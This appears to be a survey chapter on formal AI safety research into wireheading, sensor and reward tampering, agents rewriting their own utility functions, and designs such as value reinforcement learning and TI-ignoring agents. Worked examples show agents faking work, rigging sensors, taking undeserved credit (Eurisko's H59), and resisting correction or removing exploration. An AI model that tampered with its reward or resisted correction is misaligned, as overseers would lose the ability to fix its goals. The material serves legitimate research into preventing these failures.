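A utility function on histories must also assign a value to histories that stop. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to a wide class of such functions and prove that an optimal policy exists for continuous ones. Some of the programs AIXI considers stop making predictions partway through, and no algorithm can identify them all. The probability missing at that point could represent either the chance that the agent dies or ignorance about what happens next.

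In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the choice changes which action the agent takes. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the agent gets no reward after the interaction ends, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has a value of 2/3. An agent that ignored the missing half of the probability and rescaled the rest to add up to 1 would value action 2 at 2 and choose it. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

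### Scoring an inferred world

Hibbard's alternative is a model-based utility function, which scores the state of the world that the agent infers from its history. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history h, weighing how well each program fits against how probable it was beforehand. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible sequence of hidden states in the model, and u_q is the score for that sequence. Hibbard compares this to being confident that one's dogs are resting happily in the kitchen when one can't see or hear them. Someone who cares about the dogs has no reason to want a false picture of them, since it would make them harder to look after.

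In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a switch in the environment keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random value. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch. If it watches the switch, it can predict the value on three of every four steps and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to control what it sees, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it does not use the box.

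In both examples the agent avoids the box because it needs accurate information to act well. Hibbard notes that this reason no longer applies in a deterministic environment once the agent has learned an accurate model, since it can then predict everything without further observations. Such an agent would be indifferent to using the box. Both examples also concern environments that the agent cannot change, and Hibbard does not prove that the approach works for a broad class of agents.

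Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a general argument that if an agent's utility does not depend on the condition of its sensors, corrupting them does not directly increase its expected utility. Defining utility on the state of the world does not guarantee this independence, because the sensors are part of the world. A utility function that equals whatever value a sensor displays, even when the sensor is corrupted, is also a function of the world's state, and it gives the agent maximum utility for corrupting the sensor.

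### Fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply similar ideas to the reward function in their paper on reward tampering. They say that input tampering occurs when the agent changes the relationship between the task and the reward function's observations more than the designer intended. For example, a robot tampers with its input if it tapes a picture over its camera lens, but not if it changes what the camera shows by turning its head.

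Their example is a small grid in which the agent should push diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of that area, and it can see only four squares at a time. One tile adds a picture of a diamond to its view, and the picture stays there wherever the agent goes. The agent gets the most reward by collecting four pictures and walking to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth, all of them disappear and its view is clear again.

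One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history. The designer could reward the agent only while it follows one correct route, in this case one step up, then steps to the right, then a stop. The same construction makes any policy optimal for some utility function, so a suitable reward function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Everitt and colleagues concede that a designer who could write this function could usually program the route directly. A useful reward function would have to recognise a finished task however the agent did it, which is difficult when the agent can influence the evidence.

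Another remedy, taken from Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs. The agent plans by predicting what it will see next from a summary of its history, and the reward function can use this summary instead of the camera image. An agent with four pictures on its lens can still believe, correctly, that the goal area is empty. It has reason to keep track of the real diamonds because it could clear its lens and see them. But if the pictures were permanent, information about the real diamonds might not help predict future images, and a model trained only to make those predictions might stop representing the diamonds.

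If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has another reason not to falsify the image, because it would lose information it needs. Giving the reward function its own camera removes this deterrent, so an extra sensor that might look like a safeguard can strengthen the incentive to tamper.

### Learning values from a doubtful reward

Belief-based rewards still require someone to specify what the agent should achieve. Value learning avoids this, but the agent may try to influence what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) sets out conditions under which some value-learning agents have this problem. Everitt and Hutter use a principle from that paper in value reinforcement learning, their method for designing a safer agent.

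In their model, the agent's action leads to a state s, and a person judges it with the true utility function u*, which the agent doesn't know. The person's verdict is the inner reward, u*(s). The agent sees only

r = d(u*(s))

where d is the self-delusion function, which describes the condition of the agent's sensors. With honest sensors, d leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has rigged them to report 1, d returns 1 whatever the verdict was.

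The agent treats the reward as evidence about u*. After reaching state s and seeing reward r, it keeps only the candidate utility functions that give s a value of exactly r. Without further restrictions, this agent is no better than one that seeks reward. All the remaining candidates value s at r, so the agent can raise its expected utility by raising r.

Suppose the summariser starts with two candidates, both of which value honest work at 0.6. The first, to which it gives 90% probability, values faking at 0, and the second, to which it gives 10%, values faking at 1. If it fakes and rigs its sensor to report 1, the evidence eliminates the first candidate. It then concludes that faking was worth 1 all along, more than honest work. In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent loses on purpose and makes its sensor report a reward of 1, so that its evidence supports the unlikely hypothesis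 that losing was the aim.

Their solution restricts the agent's actions. The agent has two sets of beliefs about reward: B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility of s is r, given its beliefs about u*. It may take an action only if B and C agree about every reward in every state that might result. If the summariser submits a fake summary and rigs the sensor, the probability of observing a reward of 1 is 100% under B, but the probability that the true utility is 1 is only 10% under C, so the constraint forbids the action. The agent may still submit a fake summary without touching the sensor, but it expects this to be worth only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it does the work instead.

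For any permitted action, the agent's expected beliefs about u* after seeing the reward are the same as its beliefs before. The value of the action then simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

summed over states s and candidate functions u. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent can't gain by falsifying it. It can still learn. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change how likely one thinks it is that there is milk, but seeing some should.

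The designer doesn't have to list every form of tampering or decode the agent's internal representation of the world. But the method assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensors are uncorrupted, that at least one action satisfies the constraint, and that sensors become corrupted only when the agent corrupts them deliberately. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The constraint also permits some tampering. For example, if both candidates assign honest work a value of 0.6, the summariser may do the work and also lock its sensor at 0.6. This does no harm if the run ends there, but in a longer run it would deprive the agent of later evidence.

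Everitt and Hutter tested the method in a toy simulation with five situations and four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward and stuck at the highest. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose the sensor stuck at the highest reward. The constrained agent chose only from permitted actions, and under most settings all of these left the sensors accurate.

They derived C from B using two states in which they knew the sensors were accurate, so that the constrained agent's beliefs would meet the first assumption. A mistake here could make the method fail. If the summariser's sensor already gave fakes full marks in those states, C would also rate fakes highly, and the constraint would not detect any inconsistency in the false scores.

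### Mistaken and changing models

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that a model-based utility function needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways before wireheading becomes a concern. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

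This reply works for errors that spoil an agent's everyday performance, but a model can be accurate in familiar situations and wrong in unfamiliar ones. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted score tends to choose plans that its model overrates. Suppose the summariser considers 100 unusual ways to write a summary, each with a true quality of 0.3, and its model has an independent 1% chance of rating each one at 1. The chance that it overrates at least one is then 63%. If it does, the agent will choose that plan over honest work, which scores 0.6, and the true quality of the summary will fall by half. The agent has not tampered with anything, and its utility function gives it no reason to suspect a problem.

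Improving an agent's model of the world can also leave its goal undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent that replaces its ontology, the set of concepts with which it describes the world. If the agent's utility function refers to objects in the old ontology, the agent cannot apply it in the new one without translating it. A utility function defined on percepts avoids this problem because the set of possible percepts stays the same. However, the paper points out that designers care about changes in the world, for which a reward signal is only a proxy. The delusion box can also falsify the percepts on which such a utility function is defined.

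Hibbard's agents face this difficulty because their designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designers can only describe what to look for, such as "John Smith" and his health, and rely on an algorithm to find the matching part of the model. The algorithm may find no match, or the match may change as the agent learns. A summariser's early model might have one variable for how well a summary reflects its source, while a later model has separate variables for accuracy and coverage. If the algorithm attached the goal to coverage alone, long summaries full of errors would score well.

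Everitt and colleagues describe a version of this problem for belief-based rewards. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possible states as (0.9, 0.1), while its replacement represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function still based on the old encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed.

An agent that anticipates such a change has a reason to prevent it. It might resist further training of its model, even training that would make its predictions more accurate, or try to ensure that the reward function changes to match. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to influence its future model if it plans as though its current model will go on choosing its actions. This result assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The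 reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can earn reward by getting into situations that produce those beliefs, even when the beliefs are accurate.

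## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

An agent that replaces its utility function pursues a different goal from then on, unlike an agent that falsifies its percepts, which keeps its original goal. Whether an agent has a reason to replace its utility function depends on which function it uses to judge the replacement.

### The argument for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and protect their utility functions unless someone deliberately counteracts these tendencies. Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a change to an agent's software affects everything it does afterwards, so a faster algorithm serves the agent's goal for the rest of its existence, and a subtle change to the goal does damage for just as long. If an arsonist gave a book-loving agent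 the goal of burning books, the agent would go on to destroy what it used to value. This outcome is terrible by the agent's original goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent the change.

Omohundro doubts that forbidding self-modification would avoid the issue. A capable system that could not edit its code, or had a built-in aversion to doing so, might build a second system to run the improved computation. It might also add a layer of interpreted code on top of its own program and make its changes there.

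The argument assumes that the agent judges a new goal by its current goal and foresees how it would act on the new goal. A designer can easily build an agent that fails to do one or the other.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

In their paper on self-modification, Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts:

aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is the agent's action in the world, and uₜ₊₁ is its utility function at the next step. An agent that keeps its goal chooses uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. In a parallel version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly. The two versions allow the same changes in behaviour, because every policy is optimal for the utility function that rewards following it. Ordinary learning doesn't count as rewriting in either version, because a policy takes the whole history into account. For example, a program that learns which chess moves work is following one policy throughout.

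To value an action, the agent needs to settle which utility function will score the steps ahead and which policy will choose the actions in them. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions that settle this differently. Let h be the history so far, h′ the history after the next action and percept, and π the present policy:

- Hedonistic: Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV^π(h′)]
- Ignorant: Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ^π(h′)]
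- Realistic: Q(h, aₜ) = E[uₜ(h′) + γVₜ^πₜ₊₁(h′)]

E is the expected value, and V is the value of continuing from h′. When V has the subscript t, the agent scores every later step with uₜ, its current utility function. The realistic agent also expects πₜ₊₁, the policy it is about to adopt, to choose its later actions.

Suppose the summariser works at the present step and can also set its utility function to 1 for every history. It would then have no reason to work again, so assume it does nothing from then on, which has utility 0 under its original function. With γ = 0.9, the three agents value the choice as follows.

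| Agent | Scores later steps with | Expects later actions to follow | Value of not rewriting | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The function it will have then | Either policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The function it has now | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The function it has now | The policy it will have then | 6 | 0.6 |

The hedonistic agent gets 10 because, under this definition, the new function also scores the present step. If the old function scored that step, the total would be 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, still much more than 6. The ignorant agent expects to keep working even if it changes its goal, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present step and nothing afterwards.

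Everitt and colleagues describe a chess agent that can type a command to make its utility function always return 1. A hedonistic version enters the command and then only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. A realistic version knows about the command but doesn't use it, because a future self that got a utility of 1 for any move would be worse at winning games.

### The three theorems

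Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For the hedonistic agent, a policy that sets the utility function to 1 at every step is optimal, whatever the agent does in the world. No step can be worth more than 1, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that limit in every possible future. The result still holds if the agent correctly predicts how the rewrite will change its behaviour, because it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then.

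The agent's behavior after the rewrite is less certain. Everitt and colleagues describe a worst case in which the agent cares only about surviving to receive its high scores and is hard to stop, and a milder case in which it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which conditions lead to which outcome. The outcome should depend partly on how the agent values the time steps after a shutdown, since it has a reason to avoid being switched off only if it expects those steps to be worth less than 1.

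The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. It assigns equal value to two actions that do the same thing in the world but install different successors, because it expects its present policy to choose all later actions and neither its beliefs nor its utility function depends on the rewrite. It may therefore change itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock as a kind of self-modification, and an ignorant rover would not count the damage to its future decisions as a harm. They say that designers who assume actions can never affect the agent itself typically build ignorant agents.

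For the realistic agent, the theorem states that if the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions as good as the initial policy's, judged by the original utility function. The proof starts with an optimal current policy and a possible successor that would act worse after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, installing that successor has a lower expected value than keeping the current policy, so an optimal policy would not make the change. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

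The realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways. It could halve every utility, which would leave its ranking of actions the same. The theorem also covers only the actions the agent actually takes, so a successor might have terrible plans for what to do after pressing a certain button, as long as it never presses the button. Those plans would matter only if something outside the model, such as a hardware fault, pressed it.

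Hibbard had already proved that a self-modifying agent would not choose to change its utility function, but his proof assumes that the agent rewrites itself only for a strict gain in value. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ignorant agent would also keep its utility function under that assumption. The ignorant summariser values both options at 6, so it keeps its goal if it breaks ties in favour of keeping it and may lose it otherwise. Their theorem holds however the realistic agent breaks ties.

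Current-utility evaluation means scoring possible futures with the agent's present utility function, even if the agent would have a different one by then. The ignorant agent does this too, so it is not enough to make an agent safe from its own rewrites. It also doesn't make the goal a good one. Everitt and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone but alters the chess program to report high rewards. In Omohundro's version, a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can simply increase the count. Current-utility evaluation would preserve that flawed goal.

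### When the rewrite itself has consequences

The theorem for realistic agents assumes that the agent's beliefs and utilities do not depend on its self-modifications, so a rewrite can affect the future only by changing what the agent does. A designer could drop the assumption about utilities and penalise every rewrite, but this would also rule out useful ones, such as a change that lets the agent make the same decisions faster.

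Omohundro's talk includes a case in which the utility function refers to itself. The function measures the total future time for which the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. Suppose it assigns 1 to each such step. Under this function, an agent with γ = 0.9 gets a utility of 0 if it leaves the function alone and 9 if a function that is always zero replaces it at the next step. An agent that judges the options by its current function will therefore erase its goal. Omohundro calls this function "very obscure" and thinks that designers would probably not want to build it. As a second exception, an agent may benefit from deleting parts of its function that it never expects to use, if the function takes up a lot of storage.

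When others can inspect an agent's code, their beliefs about the agent depend on how it modifies itself. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the example of an agent that adds a preference for costly revenge to its utility function and shows the result to its rivals. If the change deters them from attacking, it may serve the agent's original goal, even though the agent would now carry out revenge that it would not have chosen under that goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a similar case, in which a criminal system agrees to add law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid prison.

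*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI in environments that can read the agent's code but not write to it. The paper introduces a test called the Simpleton Gambit. According to the *Simpleton Gambit* reference page on the online forum LessWrong, the agent can get more reward than it could any other way, but only by making itself unable to do anything except some default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts this trade.

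Suppose someone offers the summariser a reward of 1 per step, starting at the next step, if it replaces itself with a program that only repeats a default action. If its utility is the reward it receives, accepting is worth 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 and refusing is worth 6. The summariser is a realistic agent with an unchanged goal, and it still gives up its ability to choose. If the offer is false, accepting is worth only 0.6 and the agent cannot recover. It should accept if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be genuine, so a convincing lie could disable it.

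Orseau and Ring also considered environments that can alter the agent's memory, and found that in some of them only truly random behaviour is optimal.

### Limited foresight

The theorems also assume that the agent plans without limits. A realistic summariser that planned only ten steps ahead would predict no loss from a rewrite that left its behaviour unchanged until step 20. The theorems further assume that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, and how. A real agent would have to learn these effects and could get them wrong, and Everitt and colleagues name this assumption as the next one to relax.

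Mistakes of this kind reduce utility more than ordinary ones. The summariser loses at most 0.6 by doing nothing for a single step, but it loses 5.4 of its expected total of 6 if a rewrite leaves it idle from the next step on.

Even an agent that knows the risk may accept it. Suppose a rewrite would raise the quality of the summaries from 0.6 to 0.7 from the next step on, but has a probability p of corrupting the goal and leaving the agent idle. Success is worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.9 and failure is worth 0.6. Leaving the code alone is worth 6, so the rewrite is the better choice whenever p is below 1/7, or about 14%. An agent that accepted ten such rewrites in a row, each with a 10% chance of corrupting its goal, would have only a 35% chance of keeping the goal, even though each decision was correct according to the utility function it put at risk. The strength of an agent's tendency to preserve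 its goal therefore depends on what else it can gain.

### Rewriting only with a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposes a stricter rule for an agent that can edit all of its own code. A Gödel machine starts with a program that deals with its environment and a second program, the proof searcher, that runs alongside it. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its utility function, and what the designer knows about the environment. It looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code. When it finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

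Schmidhuber proves that, if the axioms are consistent, the machine won't settle for the first improvement it finds and miss a better one. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing to search, so a proof in favour of switching has to show that switching also beats whatever the searcher would have found later. Suppose the summariser could adopt a rewrite now that raises its quality to 0.7 but blocks all later rewrites. Adopting it is worth 6.9. If the searcher would find a rewrite at the next step that raises quality to 0.9, waiting is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 7.29 = 8.43, so no valid proof favours the earlier rewrite.

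The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the change is an improvement under the old function. This is current-utility evaluation with a proof requirement. It does not guarantee that the machine stays intelligent. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, and the machine may then delete most of its software. The result also depends on how the axioms define reward. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, total reward increases by 3 whenever two particular memory bits are both 1, on the assumption that only external inputs can change those bits. If the machine could write to them itself, the same axiom would reward it for setting them to 1.

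Demanding a proof rules out many good changes. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine also has limited time to find proofs. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This is only partly convincing, because people often adopt changes based on experience, without a proof. Schmidhuber does allow for machines that prove statements about probabilities, but such a machine still needs a proof before it changes itself.

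Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, warn that an agent that reasons about its own proofs may approve obviously bad changes if its reasoning is so powerful that it becomes inconsistent, and can't approve even obviously good ones if its reasoning is too weak. Suppose an agent that acts only on proofs is considering a successor that does the same. To trust the successor, the agent would like to prove that any action the successor proves to be good really is good. Löb's theorem prevents this if both use the same axioms. A consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. A system that could prove this for every statement could also prove falsehoods. The agent could instead approve successors with weaker axioms, but then each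 generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

### Agents that learn what they will become

Hibbard suggests replacing proof with statistical learning. An agent with limited computing power can't calculate what it would do with more, because the calculation would need the power that it lacks. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes that it should instead learn from its past how its own actions and resources affect the value it obtains. At time t, the agent looks back at each earlier step i and calculates

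value(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γu(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱu(hₜ)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

where hⱼ is the history up to step j. Dividing by the last term scales a short record up to the total for an endless run. If the summariser earned 0.6 on each of three steps, for example, the sum is 1.626, and dividing by 0.271 gives 6.

The agent treats these values as further observations and finds the program that best explains all its observations. It uses this program to predict the value of each possible next action and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It does not simulate its future decisions, so it needs no assumption about what form it will have later. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose playing strength rises with search depth regularly enough that someone could predict how well an improved program would play before building it. The agent can also learn from improvements it sees in other agents.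 Its predictions about kinds of rewrite it has not yet seen depend on how well its learned model generalises.

Hibbard also tries to give such an agent a goal based on human values, which may change over time. If the agent scores its actions by the values people hold just before each action, it learns to follow their changing values, but it also has a reason to make people easier to please. The alternative is to score all past actions by people's values at one moment, and to move that moment forward as time passes. The agent then has no reason to manipulate people, but it chooses each action as though the moment were fixed. It may therefore rewrite its own definition to stop the updates, preserving its current goal even though the designer wanted that goal to change.

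Hibbard chooses the first option and adds a penalty. After each action, the agent compares how people valued the same events before and after it. If people value them more highly afterwards, the action gets a value of 0. Hibbard gives three versions of the test, which forbid an increase at any later time, an increase on average, or an upward trend. Suppose a summariser flatters its readers, and this raises their rating of the same history from 6 to 8. The strictest version would give the flattery a value of 0. But the comparison does not separate the agent's influence from other causes, so it could also penalise a good summary if readers became more generous for unrelated reasons.

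The penalty applies to past actions, and it prevents similar ones in future only if the agent's model generalizes correctly from it. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the model will, and suggests that designers may have to rely on statistical confidence instead.

### Eurisko

EURISKO, an AI program of the early 1980s, is a real example of a system that interfered with its own scores. Lenat (1983) describes how it searched for new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for guiding the search. Each heuristic had a "Worth" of up to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. Heuristics could operate on other heuristics and had full access to the program's code. EURISKO designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, largely by exploiting loopholes in the rules.

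One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not at first see why. Close monitoring showed that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because the heuristics could also modify any safeguard written into the code. The eventual solution was a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

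H59 matches the formal models only loosely. It falsified the records used to calculate Worth but left the calculation itself unchanged, which is closer to input tampering than to rewriting a utility function. Nothing in Lenat's account suggests that H59 predicted its future score. The program generated many rules and favoured those with high Worth, which was enough for a rule that took undeserved credit to rise to the top.

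Lenat also reports the opposite failure. Another heuristic was that all machine-created heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. Eurisko happened to delete this heuristic among the first, which ended the problem.

### Resistance to correction

A realistic agent protects a mistaken goal as firmly as a good one. Suppose the summariser's designer has made the measured score its utility function. The agent fakes and expects a total of 10. The designer notices and plans to install the intended reward at the next step, after which the agent would work. Under the agent's current function, this future is worth 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, which is 3.6 less than if it kept faking. It would give up four whole steps of reward to prevent the change, since it would still expect 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6.

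Everitt and colleagues describe two related problems. A designer may give an agent a provisional utility function and plan to replace that function as the agent learns more about what people want, but a realistic agent has a reason to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The agent may also stop exploring. Suppose a designer makes the summariser take a random action on 5% of steps, and the summariser believes these actions are worthless. It expects a total of 5.7 with the random actions and 6 without them, so it has a reason to remove them from its code, even though doing so would remove its means of finding out if that belief is wrong.

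An agent that judged the change by its future goal would be no easier to correct. A hedonistic summariser that scores 1 by faking would also resist the designer's correction, because honest work would score only 0.6 under the new function. It would accept an update only if the new goal were at least as easy to satisfy. A design for an agent that accepts updates must therefore remove its reason to resist a harder goal without giving it a reason to seek an easier one.

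## Designs that remove the incentive to alter the reward process

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues look for agents that neither corrupt their reward function nor resist corrections to it, however capable they become. They change what the agent optimises so that it gains nothing by interfering with the reward process. They don't rely on isolating or encrypting that process, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences. To check a design, they draw a diagram of what can affect what and look for paths through which the agent could gain by interfering.

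### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the utilities whose expected sum it maximises, and circles everything else, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow from X to Y means X may directly affect Y. A dotted arrow from X to a decision means the agent knows X when it decides. The diagram contains no numbers, so a designer can draw one without knowing how strong any effect is.

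For the agent that writes summaries, a path of arrows runs from its action to the summary to its reward. If the agent can edit the grading program, another path runs from its action to the program to its reward. An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to more utility only if that thing lies on a path from its decision to its utility.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, prove this for diagrams with a single decision. They say that an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, under every optimal policy, there is a decision d for which

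E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the utility the agent gets, and U(X_d) is what it would get if X alone responded as though the agent had chosen d. Suppose the summariser's best policy is to submit a worthless summary and edit the grading program to return 1. The unedited program, which honest work would have left in place, would have scored the same summary 0, so the agent has an incentive to control the program. Such an incentive requires a path from the decision through X to a utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, then d doesn't affect X, and if no path leads from X to a utility, then changing X doesn't affect the utility. In both cases U(X_d) equals U.

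A diagram with no path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that some choice of numbers would produce one. The actual numbers may not produce one. For example, an agent gains nothing by editing a grading program that already gives everything full marks.

If every path from X to the agent's utility passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make it more informative, as when someone cleans a thermometer to read it better.

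*Agent Incentives* applies the method to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably. The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original tastes. Changes in the user's opinions would then have no effect on the reward. The prediction must be about the original user, though, and training the model on people who had already read the earlier posts would bring the problem back.

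The method cannot compare the strengths of two incentives, and the designer has to know the causal structure, which may change over time. Researchers still use the diagrams for other problems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the task of getting an AI system to report what it knows. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw a diagram of their task before they act, then revise it as they go.

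### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues test each of their designs on another version of their diamond grid, which also contains rocks. The agent can push both, but the designer wants only diamonds in the goal area. At each step the agent receives

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The implemented reward function has two parameters, Θ_diamond and Θ_rock, each set to +1 or −1. Each parameter has a tile in the grid, and its sign flips when the agent steps there. When the agent visits the user's tile, the user sets Θ_diamond to +1 and Θ_rock to −1, which is the intended reward. The signs start out reversed, so the agent initially gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds.

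The user stands on the agent's direct route to the objects. Everitt and colleagues count it as function tampering if the agent walks around the user to avoid the correction or steps on a parameter tile.

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the reward it will receive, whatever function produces that reward. In the diagram, arrows lead from the agent's action to the next reward function and from there to the next reward, so the agent may get more reward by tampering with the function. In this grid, its best plan is to set both parameters to +1 and then collect everything.

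### Optimising the current reward function

The obvious repair is current-utility evaluation, as in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine: the agent scores every future state with its present reward function. Let k be the present step, m the last step, Sₜ the state at step t and Θₜ the reward function at step t. The standard agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

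while the repaired agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

The agent cannot influence Θ_k, because it already has that function when it chooses its action. The change also removes the direct arrows from future reward functions to the agent's score.

An agent may still have an indirect incentive to alter its reward function, because its future reward function affects its later actions, and those actions affect the states that the present function scores. An agent whose reward function changes may undo its own work, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this problem "time inconsistency" and describe two kinds of agent that handle it differently.

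A "TI-considering" agent takes the inconsistency into account. Like the realistic agent in the theorems on self-modification, it predicts that its future self will follow whatever reward function it has by then. Its present action can therefore affect its next reward function, which affects its next action, then the later state, and finally the score. This gives it a reason to keep its reward function unchanged, so it walks around the user, leaves the parameter tiles alone, and gathers rocks.

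A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as though it will choose all its later actions using its present reward function. Its later actions will in fact follow the later reward functions, but it ignores this when planning. Future reward functions don't affect its score, so it neither avoids the user nor steps on the parameter tiles. It sets out to collect rocks and meets the user on the way. The user corrects the parameters, and the agent gathers diamonds as intended.

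Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area. Each agent receives the following rewards once it has finished.

| Agent | Final Θ_diamond, Θ_rock | Objects in the goal area | Reward received per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

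The TI-ignoring agent receives the least reward but is the only one that does what the designer wants. This is partly because of the grid's layout. The agent has no reason to seek a correction either, so it would have kept collecting rocks if the user had stood in a far corner.

The same reasoning applies to the faking summariser that would give up four steps of reward to stop its designer from installing the intended reward. A TI-ignoring version assumes that it will go on faking with or without the update, so it expects a total of 10 in both cases and would not give up any reward to prevent the update.

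A TI-ignoring agent is also indifferent to unwanted changes, so, unlike a TI-considering agent, it has no reason to protect its reward function from a software fault or an intruder. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

A TI-ignoring agent can also waste effort preparing for work it won't go on to do. Suppose the summariser can spend one step, earning nothing, on building templates that would raise the quality of its later summaries from 0.6 to 0.7. With γ = 0.9, it expects 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 from building the templates and 6 from working as usual, so it builds them. If the designer then asks for a different kind of summary and the templates are useless for it, the agent gets only 5.4. A TI-considering agent could have foreseen the waste, but it would also have had a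 reason to prevent the designer's request.

TI-ignoring agents can be simpler to program, because they need not predict their future reward functions. A TI-considering agent must work backwards from the last step to find what it would do at each point under every reward function it might have. Q-learning values a step by the best action available next, whether or not the agent will take it, so it may naturally be TI-ignoring. SARSA uses the action the agent does take next, and some variants of it may naturally be TI-considering.

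### Three assumptions about the reward function

The results for both agents depend on arrows that are missing from the diagram, and Everitt and colleagues state each omission as an assumption.

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can read it. The agent may then change its function to convince them that it will cooperate.
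- The reward function is uninformative, meaning that it gives no clues about how the world will develop. This fails if the user's response to a change would tell the agent something useful. A TI-considering agent might then alter its function just to see what the user does.
- The reward function is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the reward function in force at the time. Omohundro's function that pays for its own replacement by zero breaks this assumption.

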